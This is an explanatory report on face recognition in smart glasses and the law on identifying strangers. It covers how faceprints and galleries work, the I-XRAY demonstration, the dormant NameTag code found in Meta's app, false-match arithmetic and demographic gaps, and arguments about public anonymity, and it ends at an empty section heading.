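# Face recognition in smart glasses and the law on identifying strangers

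## How smart glasses can put a name to a stranger

Smart glasses are spectacles with a small computer inside. Most models on sale work with an app on the wearer's phone, and many have a camera. In *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium for the privacy regulators of the G7 countries, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, sorted them into four types. Basic models play music and take calls. Standard models, the most common among consumers, add an AI voice assistant and often a camera. Augmented reality models also have a screen that shows the wearer messages or video, and mixed reality models place three-dimensional virtual objects among the real ones.

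Face recognition software compares a face in one picture with faces in other pictures and estimates whether they belong to the same person. Any camera can supply the picture. If someone connects the software to a pair of smart glasses, the wearer can look at a stranger and learn that person's name. The stranger has not agreed to this and may not realise that the glasses contain a camera.

According to *Smart glasses*, a guide from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), no model for the general public identifies strangers yet, and Meta, the largest manufacturer, has not released its version, which it calls NameTag internally. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the European Union's national regulators agree common positions, wrote in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that pairing the glasses with face or voice recognition "poses a high risk to the rights and freedoms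 in public spaces". Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a coordinated EU position on the devices and list face recognition among the dangers.

### From a frame to a name

The process starts when a program called a face detector scans a frame, which is one still image from the camera, and marks each face. The program also locates a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then uses these landmarks to rotate and scale the picture until the eyes sit at fixed positions, so that a tilted head does not cause errors in later steps. The process may stop here if the face is tiny, blurred or turned well away from the camera.

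The straightened face goes into a neural network trained on a very large number of photographs. The network turns the face into a list of numbers, commonly 128 or 512, called a faceprint (engineers also call it a face template or an embedding). The numbers are useful only together, and none of them measures a simple feature such as the width of the nose. Training adjusts the network until two photographs of the same person produce nearly the same list, even when they were taken ten years apart in different settings, while photographs of different people produce clearly different lists.

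The software then has to measure how close two lists are. A common method treats each faceprint as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

s(q, g) = (q · g) / (|q| |g|)

Here q is the new faceprint and g is a stored one. The score s is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the faces have little in common. The system's operator picks a threshold, t, and the software treats two faceprints that score above t as the same person. Lowering t makes the software match more lookalikes but miss fewer people whose hair, age or lighting has changed.

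The stored faceprints make up the gallery, and adding someone's faceprint to it is called enrolment. Some people enrol themselves, for instance to open an office door. Others are in a gallery because a company copied their photographs from the web. Each entry has a label, usually a name or a link to a profile, which the software returns when it finds a match. So even with an excellent camera, the glasses cannot correctly name someone who has not been enrolled.

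After face recognition produces a name, an ordinary text search often reveals more. A name and a town or employer are usually enough to find a workplace page or a social media account. In the United States, people-search sites, which compile public records into profiles, can add a home address, a phone number and the names of relatives. The glasses, the phone or a remote server can do any of this computing. The wearer sees the same answer wherever it happens, but the choice of machine determines who holds the faceprints.

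### Identification, verification and simpler uses

Unlocking a phone with a face uses the same kind of faceprint, but the software compares the new face only with the faceprint the owner enrolled earlier. This one-to-one comparison, called verification, tests whether a face belongs to one claimed person. Naming a stranger requires identification, a one-to-many comparison, because the stranger has claimed no identity that the glasses could check. The software computes s for every entry in the gallery and returns the best match if it clears the threshold.

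At the same match threshold, searching a gallery is also more likely to produce a false match than making a single comparison. Suppose a comparison between two different people wrongly scores as a match with probability f. If the errors are independent, a search for someone who is not in a gallery of N people returns a wrong name with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. If f is one in a million, a phone making one comparison would unlock for a given stranger one time in a million, while a search through a million people at the same threshold would return a wrong name about 63% of the time. Operators of large galleries therefore have to set stricter thresholds, which makes them miss more genuine matches.

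People also use "face recognition" loosely for technology that doesn't identify anyone. A camera that draws a box around a face to focus on it has only detected the face. Software that estimates a trait such as age does more than detect a face, but it needs no gallery and returns no name. A passer-by is unlikely to be able to tell which of these smart glasses are doing because, as the CNPD points out, the indicator light does not always show every feature that is running.

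### The I-XRAY demonstration

In 2024 two Harvard engineering students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built the whole chain from existing services and called it I-XRAY. Nguyen posted a video of it in September, and by October newspapers around the world were writing about it.

One of the people in the video was Kashif Hoda, whose account appears in The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn’t hard* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Hoda was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when Nguyen, in thick-framed glasses, asked him for directions. A few minutes later Nguyen came back and asked whether he was the person working on "minority stuff for Muslims in India". Hoda worked in biotechnology, but he had once been a journalist and had written about marginalised communities there. He shook Nguyen's hand, caught his train, and found out what had happened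 a month later, when a friend spotted him in the video. Ardayfio tried something similar on a woman at the station. *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024) reports that he greeted her by name and suggested that they had met through a local foundation, and she agreed that they had.

The glasses were Ray-Ban Metas, which can stream live video to Instagram. The students' program, running on a computer, picked out faces from the stream and sent screenshots to PimEyes, a commercial search engine that looks for other pictures of a face on the web. The web pages PimEyes returns may not include a name, so a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, read the results and proposed a name and an occupation. The system then looked up the name on a people-search site for an address, a phone number and relatives.

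*I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024), the document that accompanied the video, dates the system's components to between 2017 and 2023. Henkel and Kremer report that the glasses cost a few hundred dollars and the coding took four days. "All the tools were there," Nguyen told the Times. "We just had the idea to combine them together." The students gave the language model much of the credit for making that combination possible. Someone with a face search engine could already have identified a person in an afternoon by reading through the results, but the model did that reading automatically.

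The system worked less well than the video suggests. The students told The Star's reporter that the process took a minute and a half and worked on about a third of the people they tried. *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?*, from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site Context, says it took just under two minutes to find a name. These are informal figures from a student project, and they don't explain why the other attempts failed. The frame may have been poor, PimEyes may have had no picture of the person, or the pages it found may not have included a name. The students also told Context that a company with full control of the camera feed or its own database could cut the time to ten seconds. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, since their version sent video through Instagram and screenshots through somebody else's website.

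Nguyen and Ardayfio never released the code, and they removed the list of components from a later version of *I-XRAY* "for reasons of public security and privacy". By then they had already disclosed practically all the parts and how they fitted together, according to heise online's *Students identify passers-by with Meta's smart glasses*. Instead of the tool, they published advice on how to opt out of face search engines and people-search sites. PimEyes blocked their accounts for uploading photographs of people without consent.

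How much the glasses themselves mattered is debatable. Meta's spokesperson said that the method would work with any camera, phone or recording device, and that the Ray-Bans at least have a light that comes on during recording. The students largely agreed on the first point, telling The Register, a technology news site, that 99 percent of their set-up would work without the glasses. That is a fair description of the software, but a stranger who points a phone at someone's face for several seconds tends to get noticed, and heise online sensibly objects that glasses attract much less attention. Hoda did not notice the light while talking to Nguyen at close range.

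### How many people wear them, and who makes them

Sales figures give only a rough idea of how many camera glasses are in use. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with Meta, sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026) puts the total since the Ray-Ban Meta launch in October 2023 at around 9 million. Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million shipments from all makers in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year before. Meta accounted for 3.4 million of them, according to EconoTimes' *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million* (2026). These figures suggest that about 12 million pairs of Meta glasses had reached shops or buyers by the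 middle of 2026, though some of these are surely not in use.

Other firms define the category differently and report different growth rates, but they agree that Meta dominates it. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Model Shipments Tracker* puts Meta's share of shipments at about 84% in the same six months. The firm describes the other makers as small and the rest of the market as highly fragmented. Meta's share had been 82% in the second half of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Shipments Grew 139% YoY in H2 2025* (2026). KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* reports that sales growth for the Ray-Ban Metas slowed in the third quarter.

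Meta will also soon face a much larger competitor. In November, Google opened orders for camera glasses that Samsung engineered and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed (Izadi, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, 2026). They ship in the United States and South Korea on 10 December 2026, with prices starting at $395, according to Gizchina's *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395* (2026).

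### The law in outline

When Nguyen and Ardayfio presented I-XRAY to a Harvard class on privacy, a student asked whether it was legal. Nguyen replied that they had violated some companies' terms of service but not the law. He was probably right about the face recognition itself in Massachusetts. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the Times that the state does not prohibit identifying people in this way, though it does forbid recording conversations without consent, even in public. The answer could be quite different elsewhere.

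The United States has no federal law specifically on face recognition, but the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires a company to get a person's written consent before it collects their faceprint. If a company collects a faceprint without that consent, the person can sue it without waiting for a regulator to act.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including footage from smart glasses. It places the legal duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. The regulation does not apply to what an individual does as part of a purely personal or household activity. Article 9 treats biometric data used to identify someone as a special category, like health data, and forbids processing it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

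## Whose faces the glasses can name, and how often they are wrong

Which people smart glasses can name depends on the gallery, the set of known faces that the software searches for a match. With the same camera and software, one pair might name only the wearer's friends while another names most of the people in a train carriage. The gallery also affects how often the wearer sees a wrong name, partly through its size and partly through the share of passers-by who are in it.

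### Four kinds of gallery

A personal gallery contains only people the wearer has enrolled, one at a time. Photo apps on phones work in much the same way when the owner types a name under a face. The wearer usually knows everyone in the gallery already, so the glasses are little more than a memory aid. *Challenges and Trends in Egocentric Vision* (2025), a survey of research on video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, mentions a face recogniser that one team built for Google Glass, an early pair of camera glasses, to help wearers in social situations. A gallery for that purpose needs to include only people the wearer is likely to meet again.

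A contacts gallery contains the people connected to the wearer on a social platform. The platform already has their names and photographs, so it can enrol them all at once without the wearer photographing anybody. The wearer will know most of them at least loosely, but the gallery may also include a colleague from fifteen years ago or a stranger who accepted the wearer's friend request.

Glasses with a public-profile gallery can name strangers, because the gallery contains everyone with a public account on the platform.

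The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was considering two versions of NameTag. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App*, one would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, and the other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* adds that wearers would not be able to look up everyone they met. In the public-account version, that limit would protect only people without a public account.

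An open-web gallery contains anyone whose photograph a company has copied from the internet. PimEyes, the search engine behind I-XRAY, has one. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists Eyematch.ai and Lenso.ai alongside it. Clearview AI, which many American police forces use, claims to have more than 70 billion face images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. That is several times the world's population, so many of the images must show the same people. People without any account can end up in a gallery like this because their photograph is on a staff page or in a local newspaper's coverage of a school fair.

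A manufacturer can move from one kind of gallery to another just by supplying more faceprints, without changing the camera or the recognition software. Even the smallest gallery affects people who are not in it, because the software must compute a passer-by's faceprint to check for a match. The system's designers choose what happens to that faceprint afterwards.

### NameTag as found in Meta's app

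On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that the phone app for Meta's glasses contained an unreleased version of NameTag. Much of the code had been there since January, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, and the app was on more than 50 million phones. The same day, Buchodi (2026) published a technical analysis of the Android version, *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*. Meta removed nearly all of the code a day later.

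The app downloaded three models from Meta, about 100 megabytes in total. One detects faces in a picture, a tiny second one crops and aligns each face, and the largest turns the aligned face into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers. The published design that this largest model resembles uses 128 to 512. A longer faceprint can hold more detail, but it doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Buchodi notes that finding such models in an app doesn't prove that the app recognises anyone, since plenty of apps only detect faces.

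The gallery, a database on the phone, is stronger evidence. It has one table of people and their names and another of faces, each linked to a person. A search index holds faceprints of exactly the length the largest model produces and compares them by the angle between them. The database belongs to a system that Meta uses to synchronise data across devices, and is in a part designed to receive its contents from elsewhere.

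To test whether the parts worked together, Buchodi fed a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault directly to the app's recognition code. With the gallery empty, no alert appeared, but the app saved the cropped picture of the face and its faceprint as two files in a folder named NameTagsPending. Buchodi then put a single faceprint in the gallery and ran the code again. The phone showed an alert headed "Person recognized", with the words "Recognized Michel Foucault" below, and the app saved nothing to the folder.

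The app kept files only on the people it could not name. The files remain after the phone restarts, and Buchodi takes the folder's name to mean faces still to be identified. If a name arrived later, the software would have what it needed to attach it to a stranger the wearer had passed days before. The files could have a more ordinary purpose, such as a planned prompt asking whether the wearer wants to add someone they have just met. Even then, the phone would store strangers' faceprints until the wearer answered.

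Buchodi could not show that any of this ran for ordinary users. The feature's menus did not appear on a normal account, the screen the alert was meant to open was missing, and the recognition code ran only because Buchodi started it by hand. Buchodi also did not see Meta send names or faceprints to the phone. A trial with one photograph and one gallery entry is too small to show how accurate NameTag would have been.

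The code also doesn't show which gallery Meta intended to use. Part of the interface was called "Connections", which suits a contacts gallery, but the database would accept any list of people. The file sizes may be a better clue. Each faceprint takes up 8,192 bytes, so 500 contacts would need about 4 megabytes and a million people about 8 gigabytes, already a burden on many phones. A billion people would need about 8 terabytes. Compression could shrink these files considerably, and Meta could send each phone only the people likely to be nearby. Still, storing the entire gallery on the phone is more practical for contacts than for everyone on Instagram.

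### How a tiny error rate produces wrong names

Apple claims that its Face ID phone lock has a false match rate of about one in a million, a figure Grother quotes. Suppose smart glasses did equally well, so that f, the chance of a false match per comparison, is one in a million. The chance that the glasses give a wrong name to someone outside a gallery of N people is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which engineers call the false positive identification rate. While N × f is small, this rate is almost exactly N × f, so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many wrong names.

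| People in the gallery | Chance of a wrong name for each unenrolled passer-by | False match rate that would keep this chance at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 20 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 200 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 2 billion |

Grother applies the formula to a casino that checks its visitors against a book of 500 known cheats. Each innocent visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of matching somebody in the book. If 10,000 people come in a day, the casino should expect about five false alarms.

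Glasses with a gallery of 500 contacts have the same problem. Imagine a wearer who passes 1,000 people in a day, of whom two are enrolled, and suppose that the software catches 90% of true matches:

- Correct alerts: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- Wrong alerts: 998 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.5
- Share of alerts that are wrong: 0.5 / (1.8 + 0.5) ≈ 22%

The software makes a mistake with only one stranger in 2,000, but the strangers outnumber the friends by 499 to one, so over many such days about a fifth of the alerts would name the wrong person.

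The share of alerts that are wrong depends on how many of the people nearby are enrolled. At a party of 100 guests, half of them enrolled, the same glasses would give on average 45 correct alerts and 0.025 wrong ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be wrong. In a foreign city where the wearer has no contacts, every alert would be wrong. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) points out that any result for a person who is not in the gallery has to be a false positive. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a single accuracy figure that was true but of little use for judging whether to trust a particular alert.

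The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but real ones are not. Someone who looks like one member of a family probably looks a bit like the others too. Grother lists twins, siblings and records that file one person under two identities among the causes of unusually high scores between supposedly different people. Such resemblances concentrate the false matches on fewer passers-by, each of whom matches several entries. But they cannot push the rate above N × f, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Assuming independence is therefore fairly harmless for a small gallery. Assuming that f is the same for every face and every picture is more dangerous.

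Video can also increase the risk of a false match, because the glasses may capture a passer-by in dozens of frames, and each frame they search is another chance for an error. A designer could instead use the extra frames to reduce false matches by requiring the same match in several frames before the glasses alert the wearer.

### Larger galleries and stricter thresholds

Operators of large galleries can avoid a 63% rate by setting a stricter threshold, but they will then miss more true matches. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews the research on why this trade-off gets harder as galleries grow. The highest score among the wrong faces gradually rises because a larger gallery is more likely to include a close lookalike, while the scores of true matches hardly change. In one of the studies it covers, with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000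 people, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by roughly the same amount each time the gallery doubled.

Some algorithms don't follow the formula. Grother notes that their false positive identification rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, and a buyer can find out which ones do this only by testing them on large galleries.

Other systems have no threshold and return a list of the closest faces for a person to review. Grother calls this mode "investigation", as opposed to "lights out" identification, where the system gives an answer without anyone checking it. If the person being searched for isn't enrolled, every face on the list is wrong, and only the reviewer can catch the error. NameTag's alert was a lights-out identification. I-XRAY began with a list of search results but passed it to a language model instead of a person.

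How well wearers can check a match themselves depends on whose faces are in the gallery. According to Grother, people can outperform software on faces they know well but are far worse than software on unfamiliar ones. If the glasses name an old friend and the woman across the street is plainly someone else, the wearer will ignore the alert. A wearer who gets a stranger's name has no memory of that person's face to compare with the one in view. The stranger's profile picture may not help much either, because the software picked that person for their resemblance to the face in view.

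These rates all exclude cases where the software matches the face correctly but returns the wrong name. This can happen when somebody has used another person's photographs for a fake account, or when a web page names several people under one group picture. Personal galleries mostly avoid this because the wearer typed the names.

### Results from NIST's tests

NIST runs the best-known independent tests, trying software that companies submit on large collections of photographs the companies have never seen. The Federation of American Scientists reports that by early 2025 the best algorithm could search a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots with a false positive identification rate of 0.3% while missing 0.05% of the people in the gallery, or about one in 2,000. Errors on this task had fallen fivefold since 2020. Under the independence formula, a rate of 0.3% with a gallery that size implies about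 one false match in 500 million comparisons. With good pictures, the best software can therefore use a very strict threshold and still miss few people.

The results have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition, announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest identification tests, including a search of 12 million mugshots. It also reported that, in a test using visa and border photographs, it made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry. The company probably chose its most flattering rankings, but the improvement fits NIST's long record, in which errors have halved about every two years.

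In a less formal test, Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and ran ten algorithms on other pictures of himself. They ranked him first, with a high score, even for a photograph in full profile and another with his face in shadow, though some algorithms had trouble with a few of his pictures. The test covered only one person, but it suggests that turning away from the camera no longer reliably protects someone who is in the gallery.

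If two of the 1,000 people in the earlier example are enrolled, a false alert rate of 0.3%, taken from NIST's figures, produces about three wrong alerts for every two correct ones. If the gallery instead includes 700 of the 1,000, the other 300 would trigger about one wrong alert, against nearly 700 correct ones. A very large gallery can therefore give more trustworthy answers in the street than a small one, provided it leaves few people out. This means that the most reliable version of the device can also name nearly everyone the wearer passes.

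### Poor pictures and worn cameras

Mugshots are close to ideal pictures because the face is near the camera, well lit and looking straight ahead. According to the Federation of American Scientists, when NIST gave the best mugshot algorithm photographs from a kiosk to compare with visa portraits, the algorithm missed about one true match in 30, instead of one in 500, even though people at a kiosk stand in front of it. The Federation warns that identification in poor conditions may produce many orders of magnitude more errors than one-to-one checks in controlled conditions.

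Grother's slides show that a bad picture can produce a wrong answer instead of failing safely with no answer. Turning the head away from the camera increases both misses and false matches. In another of his examples, a face only 32 pixels wide and 24 high gets a high score against a picture of somebody else. This matters for glasses because a face across the street may cover very few pixels. The manufacturer can set the software to ignore small or blurred faces, but it will then name fewer people.

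Errors may come from the gallery photograph, because galleries built from the web contain old pictures and young faces change quickly. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview algorithm, searching a gallery of 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had been enrolled in their early teens ten years earlier. Recognition works best for people between 30 and 60.

Evidence of how such systems perform in daily use is rare, but some comes from Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition in its shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Like the glasses, its cameras mostly scanned people who were not on the watch list. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, found thousands of false matches, and the Federation of American Scientists lists poor photographs and badly trained staff among the causes. The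 error rate can't be calculated without a count of all the faces scanned, but the false matches show that a system with a limited watch list can fail in ordinary shop conditions.

Much less public testing has been done on images from worn cameras. *Talk to Me, Not the Slides* (2026) describes a wearable assistant that helps speakers make eye contact with their audience. In one sequence, the faces shifted so far between frames that the system lost the one it was following, and motion blur then left its identification model's confidence too low to pick a new one. The system ran that model on only 6% of frames. Identification took 30 milliseconds a frame on a laptop, while tracking a face took 0.1 milliseconds. Glasses that have to save battery power would probably also need to limit how often they run identification, which would give them fewer chances to catch a sharp picture.

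This trial was small and had a different purpose, so it can't be used to estimate the false positive rate on a busy street. Researchers have also had trouble finding enough footage from worn cameras. *Challenges and Trends in Egocentric Vision* describes one team that dealt with the shortage by generating images that blended features of fixed-camera and worn-camera pictures. The team was working on re-identification, which means spotting the same person again in other footage, without needing a name.

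Better detection of when someone is not in the gallery might help more than a better camera. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta and Dhakal, 2025) describes a method that relies on many galleries holding several pictures of each person. If the top match is right, that person's other pictures should also rank near the top. If the top match is only a lookalike, the lookalike's other pictures tend to be scattered down the list. A program trained on these rankings could often tell a correct match from a lookalike, even with blurred or low-resolution pictures and faces in sunglasses. NameTag's database allowed several faces per person, so a check like this would have been possible, although nothing in Buchodi's analysis suggests that Meta planned one.

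### Differences between groups of people

False matches are more common in some demographic groups than in others. NIST measures this by comparing portraits of different people who share the same sex, age group and region of birth. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the top algorithm in March 2025 had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. The average rate across the ten best algorithms was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

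These are one-to-one comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the gaps carry over to identification when an algorithm searches a gallery by comparing the face with each entry separately, but that other algorithms need their own tests. In such tests, Grother shows that with the threshold set so that one in 500 unenrolled Eastern European women would get a false match, one algorithm wrongly matched East Asian women to other East Asian women in about one search in 16. For Eastern European men the figure was about one in 1,300.

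According to NIST, the gap between groups in false matches appears even in pristine pictures, so better photography would not remove it. One possible cause is that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group for it to learn to tell them apart well. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation. Misses vary much less between groups and depend more on the picture. A camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin will cause more of them, and so will one at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. Glasses film in whatever light there is, from the height of the wearer's eyes, so they are likely to have both problems.

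The exact ratios should be treated with some caution because NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race and does not measure skin colour directly. Cameras and lighting also differ between countries, mislabelled visa photographs can be counted as false matches, and the figures for narrow groups such as West African women over 65 rest on less data. The chief scientist of one large face recognition company told the Federation that his firm sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups. He has access to real deployments, but he also has a product to sell, and outsiders can inspect NIST's tests but not his firm's. Even if the true gap is well below 23 times, it almost certainly exists.

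The effect of unequal error rates between groups again depends on who is in the gallery. Grother gives an example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software wrongly matches two members of the smaller group once in 100,000 comparisons and two members of the larger group once in 10 million, and it never matches people across groups. If 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery walk past the camera, about 200 from the smaller group and 8 from the larger group get a wrong name.

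A contacts gallery could make this worse, because people's contacts often share their background, and so do many of the people they pass near home. If nearly all the contacts and passers-by in the earlier 500-contact example belonged to a group for which f is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the 998 strangers would set off about five wrong alerts a day, alongside the same 1.8 correct ones. Nearly three-quarters of the names shown on the wearer's phone would then be wrong.

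## Anonymity among strangers and the harm of losing it

A person is anonymous in public, even without hiding anything, when the people around them cannot connect them to a name or to a record kept elsewhere. Passengers on a train can see a woman's face, her coat and the book she is reading, but they cannot tell that she is a nurse, lives on a particular street or signed a petition last year.

Anonymity depends on who is looking, so a passenger unknown to the strangers around her is not anonymous to a colleague two rows away. It is also a matter of degree, because a determined stranger could follow her home and read the name on the doorbell.

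A name is the most common link between a person and their records, but not the only one. In *The Meaning of Anonymity in an Information Age*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1999) argued that withholding a name no longer protects people, since a combination of other details can be enough to reach them. For example, software could use one of the nameless faceprints that Meta's app saved to recognise the same stranger a week later and gradually build up a record of where they go each morning. *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* (2020) objects that Nissenbaum's focus on whether others can reach a person is too narrow. Someone whom a stranger has identified may have to change their route to work to stay out of reach, which is a harm even if the stranger never turns up.

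Anonymity differs from secrecy, which is about whether other people know a fact at all. The nurse's hospital may show her name and photograph on its website, so neither is secret, yet she is anonymous on the train. Hartzog and Selinger (2019), in *Why You Can No Longer Get Lost in the Crowd*, point out that people share much of daily life with some others but not with everyone.

People can also remain anonymous while being filmed. Those in a tourist's video of a busy street are anonymous to every viewer who doesn't know them. But glasses could name a passer-by from a single frame and delete the frame at once, so that the passer-by loses their anonymity without anyone keeping a recording. A ban on filming could therefore fail to cover identification.

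### The argument in four premises

The case against letting wearers name strangers goes roughly as follows:

1. People in public rely on the effort it takes to identify them.
2. Glasses with face recognition reduce that effort to a glance.
3. Such easy identification enables specific wrongs, such as stalking.
4. The passer-by can neither notice the identification nor avoid it.

If all four are true, passers-by face wrongs that they cannot prevent, so any protection has to come from lawmakers, manufacturers or whoever runs the gallery.

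Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, call information obscure when it is hard to find or understand. They argue that obscure information is to some degree safe, because people tend not to bother with things that take effort. An observer looks someone up only if the benefit to the observer outweighs the effort. If that takes an afternoon of searching, only a few people will do it, perhaps a private detective or a resentful former partner, but if it takes almost no effort, idle curiosity is enough. Obscurity stopped nearly everyone except the most determined people, an exception Hartzog and Selinger acknowledge.

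Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, gives a different reason to protect facts that are not secret. People disclose information in a particular setting, which has its own norms about who may pass it on, and moving the information against those norms violates their privacy. The hospital published the nurse's photograph so that patients would know who was treating them. A man on the train who uses it to learn her name has taken it out of that setting. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticizes the theory, calls it possibly the dominant one among policy-minded scholars of law and computer science.

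One objection is that a face shown in public is not private, and American courts have often reasoned this way. In 1967 the Supreme Court wrote in *Katz v. United States* that the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public". It later held that drivers on public roads cannot reasonably expect privacy in their movements.

A passer-by shows only a face, but the wearer learns a name and whatever can be found with it. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction in 1989, when it ruled that the government did not have to release criminal records from a central database. Anyone could have collected the same facts from courthouse files, but the Court recognised a privacy interest in their "practical obscurity". In 2008 a New York court objected for similar reasons to a county's online "Wall of Shame", which showed the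 names and photographs of people arrested for drunk driving, although the arrests were public record. Hartzog and Selinger concede that later courts have seldom built on the 1989 ruling, so the argument is stronger in ethics than in American law.

People objected to losing their obscurity long before face recognition. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, describes a CD-ROM that the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced in 1990. It was to list the addresses, estimated incomes and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. The companies cancelled it after an estimated 30,000 letters of protest, but insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy. Nissenbaum adds that data collectors soon went far beyond it.

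The first premise has a gap, because relying on something does not give a person a right to it. A man who gropes women on trains, for example, also relies on anonymity. The premise shows that passers-by lose something of value, but whether anyone wrongs them depends on the third premise.

The second premise is open to the objection Meta made about I-XRAY, that a phone can already do this. That is largely true of the searching, but glasses also remove the need to choose a person and point something at them. The CNIL noted in June 2026 that a phone has to be taken out of a pocket and films only what its user aims it at, while glasses film everything the wearer looks at. I-XRAY needed about 90 seconds per person, so naming 1,000 passers-by would have taken 25 hours. At one second each, it would take 17 minutes. In Gioino (2026), *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*,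 the privacy lawyer Brian Hall contrasts looking someone up on Facebook with a system that is "automatic, zero effort". Still, the second premise is about an unreleased product like NameTag, not the millions of pairs already in use.

### A perfect memory and a town full of glasses

A more interesting objection to the third premise is that a machine should not need a passer-by's consent to recognise them, because a person doesn't. Some people, whom psychologists call super-recognisers, remember almost every face they see. London's police have used them to find suspects in security footage, and nobody thinks they need consent to recognise someone they pass.

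A woman who had read every public web page and never forgot a face could walk through a station and silently know everyone's name. It is hard to say whom she would have wronged, and a defender of the glasses can fairly argue that a wearer who only glances at a name does no worse.

But only she can use her memory. A violent husband cannot borrow it, and the police cannot search it. If she charged five pounds to name anyone in a photograph, she would be running a face search engine, and the same objections would apply to her, even though she would be recognising faces exactly as before. This suggests that recognising a stranger is less of a problem than making the ability available to everyone, including the few who will misuse it. Real super-recognisers are an even weaker comparison, because they recognise only faces they have seen before and can't name someone who is new to them.

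If everyone in a town wore glasses that could name anyone, a man who groped a passenger on the bus would have thirty witnesses who knew who he was. Nobody could spy on others while staying anonymous. David Brin defended something close to this in *The Transparent Society* (1998), arguing that openness in both directions is safer than surveillance in one. Many people have also lived in villages where everybody knew everybody.

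Even when people know equally much about each other, some face more risk than others. A woman who moved to the town to escape a violent partner could lose her safety, while most of her neighbours would lose very little. Villagers at least knew the people who knew them, and those who couldn't bear being known could leave for a city.

The town is also a problem for the first premise. After ten years nobody there would rely on identification taking effort, so the premise would be false in the place where anonymity had disappeared. Contextual integrity has the same problem if the norms of a setting are whatever people have come to expect. The argument has to appeal instead to what anonymity is good for, such as visiting a clinic or a demonstration without having to explain it to anyone. *Protecting Public Anonymity*, written for Issues in Science and Technology when the film *Minority Report*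 was recent, made this kind of argument and concluded that a society which can locate and identify everybody in any public space "is not a free society".

The fourth premise is too strong. People can learn to spot the glasses, and Tech Newsday's *Meta facial recognition glasses spark backlash as detection app launches* (2026) describes an Android app that warns its user when a pair may be nearby. Some schools, courts and restaurants have banned the glasses, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026), and so has the hacker conference DEF CON, even for people with prescription lenses.

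These measures help most in places where someone controls entry. In a railway carriage, a passenger warned by an app can do little except move, and neither the warning nor a recording light can show whether the glasses are identifying anyone. Covering the face works better but is a lot to ask, and France forbids it in public. In Security.org's *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), only 20% of American adults were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses on someone in public. The premise therefore roughly holds on the street, but not in a courthouse.

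### Which harms have already happened

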